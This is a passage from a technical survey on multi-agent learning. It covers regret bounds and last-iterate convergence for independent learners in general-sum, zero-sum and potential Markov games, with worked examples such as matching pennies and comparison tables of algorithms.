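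Putting the floor on Hedge's output isn't enough, because Hedge recomputes its strategy from the running totals. In those totals $a$ would still lead by 5,000, so Hedge would lose about 4,900. Erez and colleagues show that changing the step size doesn't help. Mirror descent instead starts from its last strategy, and the floor limits how extreme that strategy can be.

For any weights $d^k$ and any fixed strategy $x^*$, the weighted regret of mirror descent satisfies

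$$\sum_{k=1}^K d^k\langle x^*-x^k,g^k\rangle\le\frac1\eta\Big[d^1D(x^*,\tilde x^0)+\sum_{k=1}^K(d^{k+1}-d^k)D(x^*,\tilde x^k)\Big]+\frac\eta2\sum_{k=1}^K d^k\|g^k-g^{k-1}\|^2 .$$

If the weights are constant, the middle sum vanishes and this is an ordinary regret bound. Otherwise, that sum is at most the total change in the weights times the largest possible distance $D$, divided by $\eta$. The player doesn't need to know the weights, but the weights have to change slowly.

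### Why the players change slowly

The weights are the probabilities with which a comparison policy reaches each state, so they change only when other players change their policies. Summed over all states, the change from one episode to the next is at most $H^2$ times the distance the other players' policies have moved. An opponent that chooses its policy by coin flip before each episode, as in the earlier example, moves as far as possible every time, which makes the bound vacuous.

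If everyone uses the algorithm, nobody moves far. The proof starts from a bound on the swap regret of the learner in one state, which has three parts:

- a constant divided by $\eta$;
- a term that grows with $\eta$ and with the squared movements of all the players;
- a negative term, proportional to $1/\eta$ and to the learner's own squared movements.

Erez and colleagues add these bounds over all players and states, with a step size of $\eta=1/(96H^2m\sqrt{SA})$. The negative terms then outweigh the positive ones, so a lot of movement would make the total swap regret negative. But swap regret can't be negative, because one of the allowed rules is to leave every action as it was. The squared movements must therefore add up to at most order $SA^3m$, apart from a logarithm, however long the run. (External regret can be negative, so the same argument would not work with plain copies of mirror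 descent.)

If the squared movements over a million episodes add up to at most 1, the movements add up to at most 1,000, or an average of 0.001 per episode. In general, total movement grows at most like $\sqrt K$. The distance $D$ can be as large as about $1/\zeta$, so shifting weights adds regret of order $\sqrt K/\zeta$. The floor adds about $\zeta$ per episode, because the player keeps trying bad actions. Setting $\zeta$ to order $K^{-1/4}$ balances the two and gives regret of order $K^{3/4}$.

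Sublinear regret in general-sum Markov games depends on the players changing their policies slowly, whereas in matrix games slow change only improves a rate that is already sublinear.

| What each player sees | Who affects the transitions | Swap regret | Episodes needed to halve the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full feedback | Everyone | $K^{3/4}$ | 16 times as many |
| Own trajectory, with every state reachable | Everyone | $K^{8/9}$ | 512 times as many |
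| Full feedback | Each player moves only its own state | $\ln K$ | About twice as many |

(Yorulmaz and colleagues describe the sublinear guarantee as limited to the last case, but the theorems that Erez and colleagues prove cover all three.)

The last case is much easier because the weights never change. Only the squared movements contribute to the regret, and they stay bounded apart from the logarithm.

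The full bound for the first case is of order $mH^3\sqrt SA^2K^{3/4}$, where $S$ counts a state separately for each step at which it can occur. With two players, two actions each, two steps and four states, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 after about 2.7 trillion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem's constant of about 10,000 raises this to about $10^{28}$ episodes. In a game of the same size where players don't affect one another's transitions, the bound reaches 0.1 after about 36 million episodes, constants included.

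### When players see only their own trajectories

Without full feedback, the players have to estimate the $Q$-values. The version for this case has each player keep its policy fixed for a block of episodes, average the rewards that followed each action in each state, and then update the policy. The players don't communicate, but their blocks have to start and end together, and the right block length depends on the number of players.

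The block length also depends on a reachability condition. Erez and colleagues assume that there is some $\beta>0$ such that every state comes up with probability at least $\beta$, whatever Markov policies the players use. This is a strong assumption, and it fails in the open-and-shut game, where the shut state never comes up if player 2 always plays Right. Unlike V-learning, their algorithm has no bonus to make players explore, so it relies on the game's transitions to reach every state.

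### What a comparison with Markov policies misses

All these results measure regret against rules that depend only on the current state, the step and the intended action. Earlier examples showed that a player with memory can beat every Markov policy, even when the other players change their policies slowly.

Suppose two players play matching pennies twice per episode in a single state. Player 1 flips a fair coin at each step. Player 2 shows Heads at both steps for the first half of the run, then gradually switches to showing Tails at both. Player 1 earns 1 per episode on average, and so does every fixed Markov policy, because Heads and Tails are each right half the time. Neither player has any swap regret against Markov rules, so by that standard the average play is an exact CE.

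Suppose player 1 plays any action at step 1, infers from the reward what player 2 showed, and matches it at step 2. This strategy earns 1.5 per episode, except during the short changeover. The average play is therefore not even a CCE if players may use memory.

Player 2 changes slowly, but its policies at the two steps change together, so its first action reveals its second.

How much this matters depends on who might deviate. If every player is a memoryless learner, none will exploit the pattern. But a newcomer with memory could, and Foster and colleagues point out that policies with memory are standard in difficult applications because they often earn higher rewards.

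### Small steps early in the episode, large steps late

Yorulmaz and colleagues have an algorithm for independent learners that has low regret even against deviations with memory. It also puts an optimistic mirror-descent learner at every state and step, though without the Blum–Mansour copies, so it controls external regret only. The main change is that the step size depends on the position in the episode:

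$$\eta_h=\eta_0K^{-\alpha_h},\qquad\alpha_h=\frac{3(H-h)+1}{3H+1}.$$

With three steps, 10,000 episodes and $\eta_0=1$, the step sizes are 0.0016, 0.025 and 0.40, so the learners at each step adapt about 16 times as fast as those at the step before.

A deviator with memory gains by using the early part of an episode to infer how the others will play later. Under this schedule, the early policies hardly change in the time the late learners take to adapt. The deviator therefore learns little from its early observations about which episode of that period it is in, and the late learners have low regret over any such period.

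The proof replaces the probability of reaching a state with the probability of each whole history. There are exponentially many histories, but this does no harm, because only the total change in their probabilities enters the bound. A policy at step $h$ moves by at most $6H\eta_h$ per episode, and the histories that lead up to step $h$ depend only on the policies at earlier steps. Leaving out factors for $m$, $H$ and $\ln A$, the regret at step $h$ is at most of order

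$$\frac1{\eta_h}+\frac{K(\eta_1+\dots+\eta_{h-1})}{\eta_h}+K\eta_h\eta_H^2 .$$

The second term comes from the shifting weights. To keep it well below $K$, each step has to be slower than the next by a factor of $K^{3/(3H+1)}$. But if the first step is too slow, the first term becomes too large. The schedule makes the largest of these terms equal, which gives an average regret of order $K^{-3/(3H+1)}$.

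The exponent shrinks as episodes get longer, because more levels of speed have to fit between the slowest learner and the fastest. The average regret is at most $\epsilon$ after

$$K=\Big(\frac C\epsilon\Big)^{(3H+1)/3}$$

episodes, where $C$ depends on $m$, $H$ and $\ln A$. For $\epsilon=0.1$ this gives:

| Steps $H$ | Average regret shrinks as | Episodes if $C=1$ | Episodes with the theorem's $C$, for two players with two actions |
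|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $K^{-3/7}$ | 215 | $1.3\times10^{8}$ |
| 5 | $K^{-3/16}$ | 215,000 | $4\times10^{24}$ |
| 10 | $K^{-3/31}$ | 22 billion | $6\times10^{56}$ |

The last column uses the best choice of $\eta_0$. Optimism helps less as episodes get longer. Without it, the third term would be $K\eta_h$ and the best exponent would be $1/(H+1)$. With $C=1$, a two-step game would then need 1,000 episodes instead of 215, and a ten-step game would need 100 billion instead of 22 billion.

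Hedge over all history-dependent policies needs far fewer episodes than the layered algorithm. In the earlier example with two states, two actions and ten steps, Hedge took about 24 million episodes to bring the average regret down to 10% of the maximum reward, whereas the layered algorithm's theorem requires about $10^{46}$. But the layered algorithm does far less computation per episode. Hedge would need at least $2^{699{,}050}$ weights here, while each layered learner stores two tables of 40 numbers. The layered algorithm's episode count also doesn't depend on the number of states.

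The algorithm doesn't need a floor under full feedback. Its distance $D$ is a smoothed form of relative entropy, which adds $1/A_i$ to every probability before taking logarithms. This keeps the distance below $2\ln(A_i+1)$, or about 2.2 for two actions, even when a strategy gives some action zero probability.

If players see only their own trajectories, they again need blocks, a floor on action probabilities and a reachability condition. The condition is milder than the one Erez and colleagues use, because each state only has to be reached with probability at least $\kappa$ when all players respect the floor. The open-and-shut game barely satisfies it. For $\epsilon=0.1$ the floor is about 0.0007 per action, so the shut state at step 2 may be reached only once in two million episodes, and the number of episodes needed grows as $1/\kappa$.

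Even with $\kappa=0.05$, the theorem requires blocks of about 160 billion episodes between policy updates for a game with two players, two actions, two steps and four states when $\epsilon=0.1$.

### Discounted games

In a discounted game, the number of steps that matter depends on the accuracy required. Yorulmaz and colleagues cut the game off after

$$L=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\big(2/((1-\gamma)\epsilon)\big)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}\right\rceil$$

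steps, run the layered algorithm on the shortened game until its average regret is at most $\epsilon/2$, and let the players choose uniformly at random after that. Everything beyond step $L$ is worth at most $\epsilon/2$, so the total error is at most $\epsilon$.

With $\epsilon=0.1$, six steps are enough for $\gamma=1/2$ and 51 for $\gamma=0.9$. Since $L$ grows only like $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, the number of episodes is of order $(1/\epsilon)^{O(\ln(1/\epsilon))}$ for a fixed $\gamma$ and a fixed number of players. This growth is quasi-polynomial, meaning faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. For $\gamma=1/2$ and $C=1$, the formula gives about $2\times10^8$ episodes for an error of 0.1, $3\times10^{21}$ for 0.01 and $5\times10^{40}$ for 0.001.

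Yorulmaz and colleagues list as an open question whether independent learners can achieve low regret in polynomial time when compared only with Markov policies. Under full feedback the learners seem able to, since the cut-off argument also works for Markov deviations and Erez and colleagues prove a bound that is polynomial in the number of steps.

### Faster learning with a correlated output

Players can learn an equilibrium much faster if they don't need low regret along the way. *Õ(T⁻¹) Convergence To (coarse) Correlated Equilibria In Full-information General-sum Markov Games* proves that optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader, with suitable value updates, finds a CCE or a CE with an error of order $1/K$ after $K$ rounds, up to logarithms. *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2024) reaches a CE at nearly the same rate with Blum–Mansour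 copies and the log barrier, which Erez and colleagues also use as their distance measure. In 2025 Yorulmaz and Başar published a near-optimal rate for CCE. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes about 100 rounds at the $1/K$ rate, 10,000 at the usual $1/\sqrt K$, and 100 million at the $K^{-1/4}$ that Erez and colleagues guarantee for average play.

The method resembles V-learning without the sampling. In every round, each player updates its strategy in every state, whether or not anyone would have visited it. It also keeps a value for each state, which it moves towards the latest result:

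$$V_{i,h}^k(s)=(1-\alpha_k)V_{i,h}^{k-1}(s)+\alpha_k\big\langle\pi_{i,h}^k(\cdot\mid s),\,q_{i,h}^k(s,\cdot)\big\rangle,\qquad\alpha_k=\frac{H+1}{H+k}.$$

Here $q_{i,h}^k(s,a_i)$ is the expected immediate reward of action $a_i$ plus the expected value $V_{i,h+1}^k$ of the next state, given the other players' current strategies. Since $\alpha_k$ shrinks, the values soon change very little from one round to the next, so each state becomes a nearly fixed matrix game, in which optimistic learners do especially well.

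All players use the same learning rate in all states, so, as in V-learning, the local learners need low regret only under known weights.

In every round, however, each player needs $q_{i,h}^k(s,a_i)$ for each of its actions in every state. The full feedback that Erez and colleagues assume gives the value of an action when everyone continues with their current policies, whereas here the continuation value is an average over past rounds. The player therefore needs either a model of the game together with the others' strategies, or someone who can do the calculation for it.

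A central computer with a model of the game could also find a CCE by backward induction. But for ten players with ten actions each, the usual linear program has ten billion unknowns in every state, whereas each player here updates only ten probabilities per state. Averaging over the other players' actions may still require a lot of computation, unless the rewards have convenient structure.

As in V-learning, the fast rate applies to a correlated policy that the players assemble after training and need a common random seed to play, not to the policies they use in each round. The local learners have low regret with respect to the averaged values $V$, which can differ from what the current policies would earn in a real episode. A player who used the current policies during training might therefore have high regret, even though the final policy is nearly an equilibrium. Erez and colleagues likewise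 say it is unclear whether an earlier algorithm of this type, whose error falls as $K^{-3/4}$, has any regret guarantee.

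## In zero-sum games, do the players' current strategies converge?

In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret brings the players' average strategies close to a Nash equilibrium, and V-learning's averaged policy is also close to one. Neither result covers the players' current strategies, known as the last iterate. Two players can have averages very near equilibrium while each could easily exploit the other's current strategy. Averages can also be hard to compute. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, point out that nobody knows a clean way to average neural network policies.

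The usual measure of distance from equilibrium is the duality gap, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best reply while the other's strategy stays fixed. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if player 1 shows Heads with probability $p$ and player 2 with probability $q$, the gap is $|p-\tfrac12|+|q-\tfrac12|$.

### Hedge against Hedge

Hedge is easiest to follow in matching pennies through the log-odds $u=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $v=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. In each round, the log-odds move by $\eta$ times the difference between the rewards of Heads and Tails:

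$$u^{k+1}=u^k+\eta\,(2q^k-1),\qquad v^{k+1}=v^k-\eta\,(2p^k-1).$$

If player 1 favours Heads, player 2 drifts towards Tails. Player 1 then follows to Tails, player 2 moves back to Heads, and the pair $(p,q)$ keeps circling the equilibrium at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Players who start at the equilibrium stay there, but any disturbance starts the circling.

Suppose player 1 starts at $p=0.75$, player 2 starts at $q=0.5$, and both use the step size that minimises Hedge's regret bound over 10,000 rounds, about 0.0235. The pair $(p, q)$ cycles about 16 times in those rounds. At first each probability swings between 0.25 and 0.75, and by the end between about 0.13 and 0.87.

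The averages are close to one half all the same. Adding up the first update over $K$ rounds gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}q^k-\frac12=\frac{u^{K+1}-u^1}{2\eta K}.$$

Player 2's average can therefore be far from one half only if player 1's log-odds have changed a lot. In this run the log-odds change by at most about 3 and $2\eta K$ is 471, so player 2's average is within 0.007 of one half.

The strategies drift outwards because Hedge updates them in discrete steps. If the players adjusted their strategies continuously, the product $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ would stay constant, and they would go round the same closed curve for ever. In the $(u,v)$ plane this curve is convex and Hedge moves in straight steps along its tangent, so every step lands outside it. If the players use smaller steps in later rounds, they still drift outwards, but more slowly.

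Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that in any zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, Hedge moves the players' strategies away from it and towards the boundary, where some actions have probability close to zero. The result also covers decreasing step sizes and other follow-the-regularised-leader methods. Cheung, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, proved convergence to the boundary for any constant step size. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, found that strategies also diverge when players sample their actions and learn from the outcomes.

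In a run of fixed length $K$, the players' current strategies drift only a limited distance from equilibrium, because the recommended step size shrinks as $K$ grows. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, for example, their distance from it doubles over the run, whatever $K$ is.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies the continuous-time version of the follow-the-regularised-leader family. If the equilibrium gives every action positive probability, nearly every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The players' average regret still falls as $1/t$, faster than the $1/\sqrt t$ that is possible in discrete rounds against an arbitrary opponent. So even very low regret doesn't imply that the players' strategies converge. These dynamics can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it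 involves no randomisation.

### Optimism

Optimistic Hedge treats the latest reward vector as a forecast of the next one. In matching pennies, player 1's update becomes

$$u^{k+1}=u^k+\eta\,(2q^k-1)+2\eta\,(q^k-q^{k-1}).$$

When player 1 favours Heads, player 2's probability of Heads is falling, so the last term is negative and pulls player 1's probability back towards one half. Near the equilibrium, this pull is twice as strong as the outward drift. With the same small step size, the distance from equilibrium now halves over 10,000 rounds instead of doubling.

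Optimistic players can also take larger steps. With $\eta=0.2$ and the same starting point, both probabilities are within about 0.002 of one half after 1,000 rounds. With plain Hedge and the same step size, the probabilities would by then be swinging between less than 1% and more than 99%.

*Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) proved that optimistic Hedge converges in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium, but convergence can be extremely slow. For any number of rounds, there is a game with two actions per player in which the strategies are still a constant distance from equilibrium after that many rounds. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) traced this to equilibria in which some action is played very rarely. The strategies then spend long periods near the boundary, where large changes in log-odds barely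 change the probabilities and the pull back toward the interior almost vanishes.

If $\delta$ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium, their rate of convergence is of order $\exp(-e^{-1/\delta}\,t)$ after $t$ rounds, and a matching lower bound shows that this dependence on $\delta$ is unavoidable. Ignoring constants, a game with $\delta=0.1$ takes about 3,000 times as many rounds as one with $\delta=0.5$. When each player has two actions, the best of the first $t$ rounds has, for any $\delta$, a gap of order $1/\sqrt t$ up to logarithms, but the players would have to know which round that was.

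### Regularisation

The other repair pays players a little for randomising. With entropy regularisation, an action $a$ that a player uses with probability $x(a)$ gets a bonus of $-\tau\ln x(a)$, which grows as the action becomes rarer. Hedge then becomes

$$x^{k+1}(a)\;\propto\;x^k(a)^{\,1-\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta g^k(a)} .$$

The exponent $1-\eta\tau$ shrinks the log-odds in every round. In matching pennies, this shrinkage outweighs the outward drift when $\tau$ exceeds about $\eta/8$. With $\eta=0.0235$ and $\tau=0.05$, a small distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 0.11% per round and falls to a hundredth of its initial size after 4,200 rounds.

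The players converge to the equilibrium of a slightly different game, though, because the bonuses are part of their payoffs. The equilibrium stays the same in matching pennies but changes in the open-and-shut game. In the matrix for step 2, player 1's equilibrium probability of playing Top is 0.667, and $\tau=0.05$ changes it to 0.641. A larger $\tau$ speeds up convergence but moves the equilibrium further from the original one, so most methods lower $\tau$ over time.

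### What it costs when players see only their own rewards

*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gave the first last-iterate rate for matrix games under bandit feedback. Its algorithm is Exp3 with the entropy bonus and a floor under every probability. In round $t$, the step size is $t^{-5/8}$ and the regularisation $\tau$ is $t^{-1/8}$. With high probability, the gap is of order $t^{-1/8}$ in every round. Ignoring constants, the gap is still 0.1 after 100 million rounds, compared with 0.0001 for average strategies, whose gap is of order $t^{-1/2}$.

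Part of this difference is unavoidable. The 2025 paper by Fiegel and colleagues proves that no pair of learners who can't see each other's actions can guarantee a last-iterate rate better than $t^{-1/4}$. The proof uses games like this one, where each entry is the probability that player 1 earns 1 and player 2 earns nothing, with the reverse otherwise:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | $\tfrac13+\varepsilon$ | $\tfrac23-\varepsilon$ |
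| **Bottom** | $\tfrac23$ | $\tfrac13$ |

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is either 0.05 or −0.05, and player 1 doesn't know which. Player 1's best probability of playing Top is 0.59 in one case and 0.43 in the other. Player 2's equilibrium strategy is to flip a fair coin in both cases. Against it, Top and Bottom each earn 1/2 whatever $\varepsilon$ is, so player 1 learns nothing about $\varepsilon$.

If player 2 plays Left with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$, the average reward from Top differs between the two games by $0.2\,\delta$. Player 1 therefore needs more rounds to tell the games apart as player 2 gets closer to equilibrium. If player 2 always plays Left, $\delta=0.5$ and the difference is 0.1. With $\delta=0.01$ the difference is 0.002, and player 1 needs about 2,500 times as many rounds to detect it.

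In general, player 1 can tell the two games apart only when $t(\delta\varepsilon)^2$ is at least a constant. If both players must have a gap of at most $f$ in round $t$, player 2 can use a $\delta$ of only about $f$, and player 1 must be able to detect an $\varepsilon$ of about $f$. So $tf^4$ must be of constant size, which gives $f$ of order $t^{-1/4}$. If only the players' average strategies need to be good, player 2 can use a large $\delta$ for as long as necessary, and the same calculation gives $t^{-1/2}$. Reducing the gap to 0.01 therefore takes about 10,000 rounds for average strategies and 100 million for current strategies, ignoring constants.

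The rate $t^{-1/4}$ is for guarantees that hold with high probability. The players can achieve a slightly better rate for the expected gap, $t^{-1/3}$, by playing badly in a small fraction of rounds. In round $t$ they explore with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and otherwise play the best average found so far. They need a shared random seed to explore in the same rounds.

In *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (April 2026), Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues reached a convergence rate of $t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. The rate holds in every round with high probability and without a shared seed. They replace the entropy with the log barrier $-\sum_a\ln x(a)$, so the bonus for an action is $\tau/x(a)$. For an action with probability 0.001, the bonus is $1000\,\tau$, compared with about $7\tau$ under the entropy.

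The log barrier also makes updates less extreme. Suppose a player with step size 0.01 takes an action that has probability 0.001 and earns nothing, which is a loss of 1. Exp3 divides the loss by 0.001 and cuts the action's probability by a factor of about 22,000. The log barrier cuts it by about 1%.

The lower bound depends on players not seeing each other's actions. In the game above, if player 1 could see whether player 2 went Left or Right, it could estimate each entry separately, even if player 2 chose between them with equal probability. Hait, Li and colleagues proved that this information restores the rate $t^{-1/2}$ (*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games…*, 2026). Their players estimate the whole reward matrix, solve the estimated game with a log barrier, and keep the solution for a period that doubles each time, so a million rounds need only about 20 updates. *Minimax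 Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) improves the dependence on the number of actions to the best possible, up to logarithmic factors.

Even with this information, good play in every round conflicts with exploration. Hait and colleagues give the example of a symmetric three-action game where action 1 beats action 2 by 1, action 2 beats action 3 by a tiny unknown amount, and actions 1 and 3 tie. To find out whether action 3 is safe, someone has to try action 2 against it, but a player who uses action 2 often can lose heavily to action 1. A player can make these tests in a few bad rounds and still have low regret, but last-iterate convergence requires playing action 2 with small probability over many rounds, so that play stays good in each one.

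### From matrix games to Markov games

In a Markov game, the matrix game in each state depends on the values of later states, which change as the players learn. An algorithm that converges in a fixed matrix game may therefore never converge in a Markov game. The main results below are for infinite-horizon discounted games, and they differ in how much the players must coordinate beforehand.

Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2020) studied independent policy gradient, in which each player adjusts its action probabilities in the direction that increases its own expected reward. One player takes much smaller steps than the other. This lets the faster player stay close to a best reply, so the slower player in effect learns to do well against an opponent who always replies well.

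In matching pennies, suppose player 2's steps are 100 times as large as player 1's. When player 1 plays Heads with probability slightly above one half, player 2 soon switches to Tails, which pushes player 1's probability back down. Player 1's probability of Heads ends up between about 0.45 and 0.55, while player 2's keeps swinging between 0 and 1. Accordingly, Cai and colleagues list the convergence guarantee as holding for one player only, on average over the run. The players also have to agree on who takes the smaller steps, which Sayin and colleagues count as implicit coordination.

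In 2021, Wei and co-authors studied a method that treats both players alike, optimistic gradient descent-ascent. It is the two-step optimistic update that Erez and colleagues later used for general-sum games, with ordinary squared distance as $D$. It brings both players' policies to equilibrium, with a gap of order $t^{-1/8}$ at the end of a run of $t$ rounds. The theorem applies to irreducible games, where, for some number $L$, players reach any state from any other within $L$ rounds on average, whatever stationary policies they use. Like the reachability condition that Erez and colleagues use, this condition rules out the open-and-shut game.

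Under bandit feedback, the players in this method also have to coordinate. To get accurate estimates, both hold their policies fixed for a number of rounds that depends on $L$, and then update all states simultaneously. They therefore need to know a bound on $L$ in advance.

### Q-learning at two speeds

Sayin and colleagues removed the need for any agreement. Each player keeps an estimate $\hat q(s,a)$ for each of its own actions and an estimate $\hat v(s)$ for each state. On its $c$-th visit to state $s$, it does the following:

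1. It draws an action from the strategy $x(a)\propto e^{\hat q(s,a)/\theta_c}$, where $\theta_c$ is a temperature.
2. It moves $\hat q(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma\hat v(s')$ for the action it took, with a step of $\alpha_c/x(a)$.
3. It moves $\hat v(s)$ towards $\sum_a x(a)\,\hat q(s,a)$, with a smaller step $\beta_c$.

Dividing by $x(a)$ gives rare actions larger steps, so all the estimates move at the same average speed, unlike in ordinary Q-learning. Because $\hat v$ changes slowly, each state behaves like a nearly fixed matrix game.

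Their simulations use $\alpha_c=c^{-0.9}$ and $\beta_c=1/c$. The two speeds separate slowly, and after a million visits $\beta_c$ is still about a quarter of $\alpha_c$.

Under the theorem, the value estimates converge to the equilibrium values, and a weighted average of each player's strategies converges to a Nash equilibrium. If the temperature falls to zero, every state must remain reachable whatever the players do. If it stays above zero, a weaker condition is enough, but the players end up only near the equilibrium. The result is asymptotic, with no convergence rate, and it doesn't cover the current strategies, which Cai and colleagues note may still cycle.

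### Fully uncoupled learning with a rate

Cai and colleagues run their regularised version of Exp3 in every state. Each player treats $r+\gamma V(s')$ as the reward, where $V$ is a slowly changing value estimate, as in V-learning. Players share nothing and don't need to know $L$.

In irreducible games, the gap of the current policies is of order $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ in every round, for any chosen $\nu>0$. A smaller $\nu$ brings the rate closer to $t^{-1/9}$ but increases the factor $L^{2+1/\nu}$ in the bound. For $L=10$, this factor is 1,000 if $\nu=1$ and $10^{12}$ if $\nu=0.1$.

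If some states can be avoided, the players may rarely visit them and so can't learn to play them well. For these games, the same authors proposed a weaker notion, path convergence. Let $Q^\star_s$ be the matrix game in state $s$ when everyone plays the equilibrium from the next step on. The path gap in a round is the duality gap of the players' current strategies in $Q^\star_s$, where $s$ is the current state. Path convergence means the average path gap over all rounds goes to zero.

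If this happens, the players use near-equilibrium strategies in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds, and their Nash-value regret per round goes to zero. But a player might still gain by deviating to reach a state the players have rarely visited, where the opponent plays badly.

The algorithm for this case adds a bonus for exploration, as V-learning does. The number of rounds in which the path gap exceeds $u$ is at most of order

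$$\frac{S^2A^3}{u^9(1-\gamma)^{16}},$$

up to logarithms. Since this number doesn't depend on how long the players continue, lowering $u$ gradually gives an average path gap of order $t^{-1/10}$. The constants are enormous. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $u=0.1$, the denominator alone contributes a factor of $10^{25}$.

### The October 2026 result

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) improved the rate for irreducible games from about $t^{-1/9}$ to $t^{-1/4}$. A matrix game is a Markov game with one state, so the lower bound by Fiegel and colleagues also applies to Markov games, and no uncoupled algorithm whose guarantee holds with high probability can have a better exponent.

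The earlier method uses one value estimate both to average out noise, which requires quick updates, and to define the matrix game in each state, which should change slowly. Zhang's algorithm, ARTD, uses $w(s)$ to define the games and a second estimate, $z(s)$, to track what the players are actually getting. It divides the run into "covers", each of which ends when the players have visited every state at least once.

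1. During a cover, $w$ and the regularisation $\tau$ stay fixed. At every visit to $s$, the player forms $Y=(1-\gamma)r+\gamma w(s')$, updates its strategy in $s$ with the log barrier, and moves $z(s)$ quickly towards $Y$.
2. At the end of a cover, the player moves $w$ towards $z$, but only by a tiny amount, however far apart they are.
3. It then lowers $\tau$, and does so more slowly if $w$ and $z$ are still far apart.

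Because the games change only between covers, the players update their strategies in every state at least once before any game changes. Zhang proves that the gap of the current policies is at most $2/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the sum of the largest gap in any state's local game and the error with which $w$ satisfies Shapley's recursion. The algorithm reduces both errors in proportion to $\tau$. It takes on the order of $\tau^{-4}$ covers to reach a given $\tau$, which gives the rate $t^{-1/4}$.

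If both players use ARTD, then with high probability the gap in every round $t$ is at most of order

$$\frac{(A_1+A_2)(L+1)^{1/4}}{(1-\gamma)^{9/4}\,(t+1)^{1/4}},$$

up to logarithms. To halve it, the players need 16 times as many rounds, compared with at least 512 times under the earlier bound. For two actions each, $L=10$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound falls to 1, out of a possible 10, after about three trillion rounds. The guarantee is therefore still far from practical even for a small game.

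ARTD players don't communicate and needn't know $L$, but each must know that the game is zero-sum and how many actions each player has, and both must start from the same initial values. Each can then work out the shared reward from its own payoff, so the two players' copies of $w$, $z$ and $\tau$ stay identical. Players who use the Q-learning method of Sayin and colleagues may not even know that they have an opponent.

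| Method | What the players must arrange or know | What converges | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent policy gradient, 2020 | Who learns slowly | The slow player's policy, on average over the run | Finite-time bound |
| Optimistic gradient descent-ascent, 2021 | A bound on $L$, and when to update | Both policies, at the end of the run | $t^{-1/8}$ |
| Sayin and colleagues | Nothing | Values and average strategies | None |
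| Cai and colleagues, irreducible games | Nothing | Both current policies | About $t^{-1/9}$ |
| Cai and colleagues, all games | Nothing | The average path gap | $t^{-1/10}$ |
| Zhang | Both action counts, common starting values | Both current policies | $t^{-1/4}$ |

### If the opponent stops learning

If an opponent's policy stays fixed, a good learner should find the best reply to it. Researchers call an algorithm that does this "rational".

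In matching pennies, Hedge easily learns a near-best response to an opponent who settles on a fixed strategy. If player 2 settles on showing Heads 60% of the time, player 1's log-odds of showing Heads rise by $0.2\,\eta$ per round, so with $\eta=0.0235$ player 1 goes from even odds to 99% Heads in about 1,000 rounds. Entropy regularisation with a fixed $\tau=0.05$ stops the rise at 98%, and lowering $\tau$ over time removes this limit.

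For uncoupled algorithms, rationality mostly follows from convergence, by an argument that Cai and colleagues credit to Wei and co-authors. The learner cannot distinguish an opponent with a fixed policy from one with only one action in each state. In that smaller game, the learner's equilibrium strategy is its best reply, so an algorithm that converges in every game must find it. The argument applies to optimistic gradient descent-ascent and to the algorithm that Cai and colleagues use in irreducible games. Independent policy gradient is also rational, although a player in the slow role will take correspondingly longer.

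Sayin and colleagues prove that their learner's value estimates and average strategies approach those of a best reply when the opponent's strategy converges. Zhang proves that the value of the current policy approaches that of a best reply to any opponent whose policy converges.

Neither result covers an opponent whose strategy keeps changing. In matrix games, the average regret of Cai and colleagues' regularised Exp3 still falls against such an opponent, but only as $t^{-1/8}$, compared with $t^{-1/2}$ for ordinary Exp3.

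## Do independent learners reach Nash equilibrium when their interests align?

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and independent learners' strategies tend to cycle. At the opposite extreme, all players receive the same reward, so a learner who raises its own expected reward raises everyone's.

Markov potential games extend this idea to players whose rewards differ. In such a game there is a single function of the joint policy, the potential $\Phi$, that tracks every player's gain from deviating alone:

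$$V_i^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}}-V_i^{\pi}=\Phi(\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i})-\Phi(\pi).$$

This must hold for every player $i$, every product policy $\pi$, every alternative $\pi_i'$ and every starting state, where each starting state has its own potential. If all players have the same rewards, their common value is a potential.

The two drivers at the crossing, who earn 3/4 for stopping, 1 for going alone and 0 if both go, have a potential too:

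| | Driver 2 stops | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 stops** | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Driver 1 goes** | 1/4 | −1/2 |

If both drivers are stopping and driver 1 starts to go, driver 1's payoff and $\Phi$ both rise by 1/4. If driver 2 then goes too, driver 2's payoff and $\Phi$ both fall by 3/4. Although each driver would rather be the one who goes, $\Phi$ changes by the same amount as the payoff of whichever driver switches.

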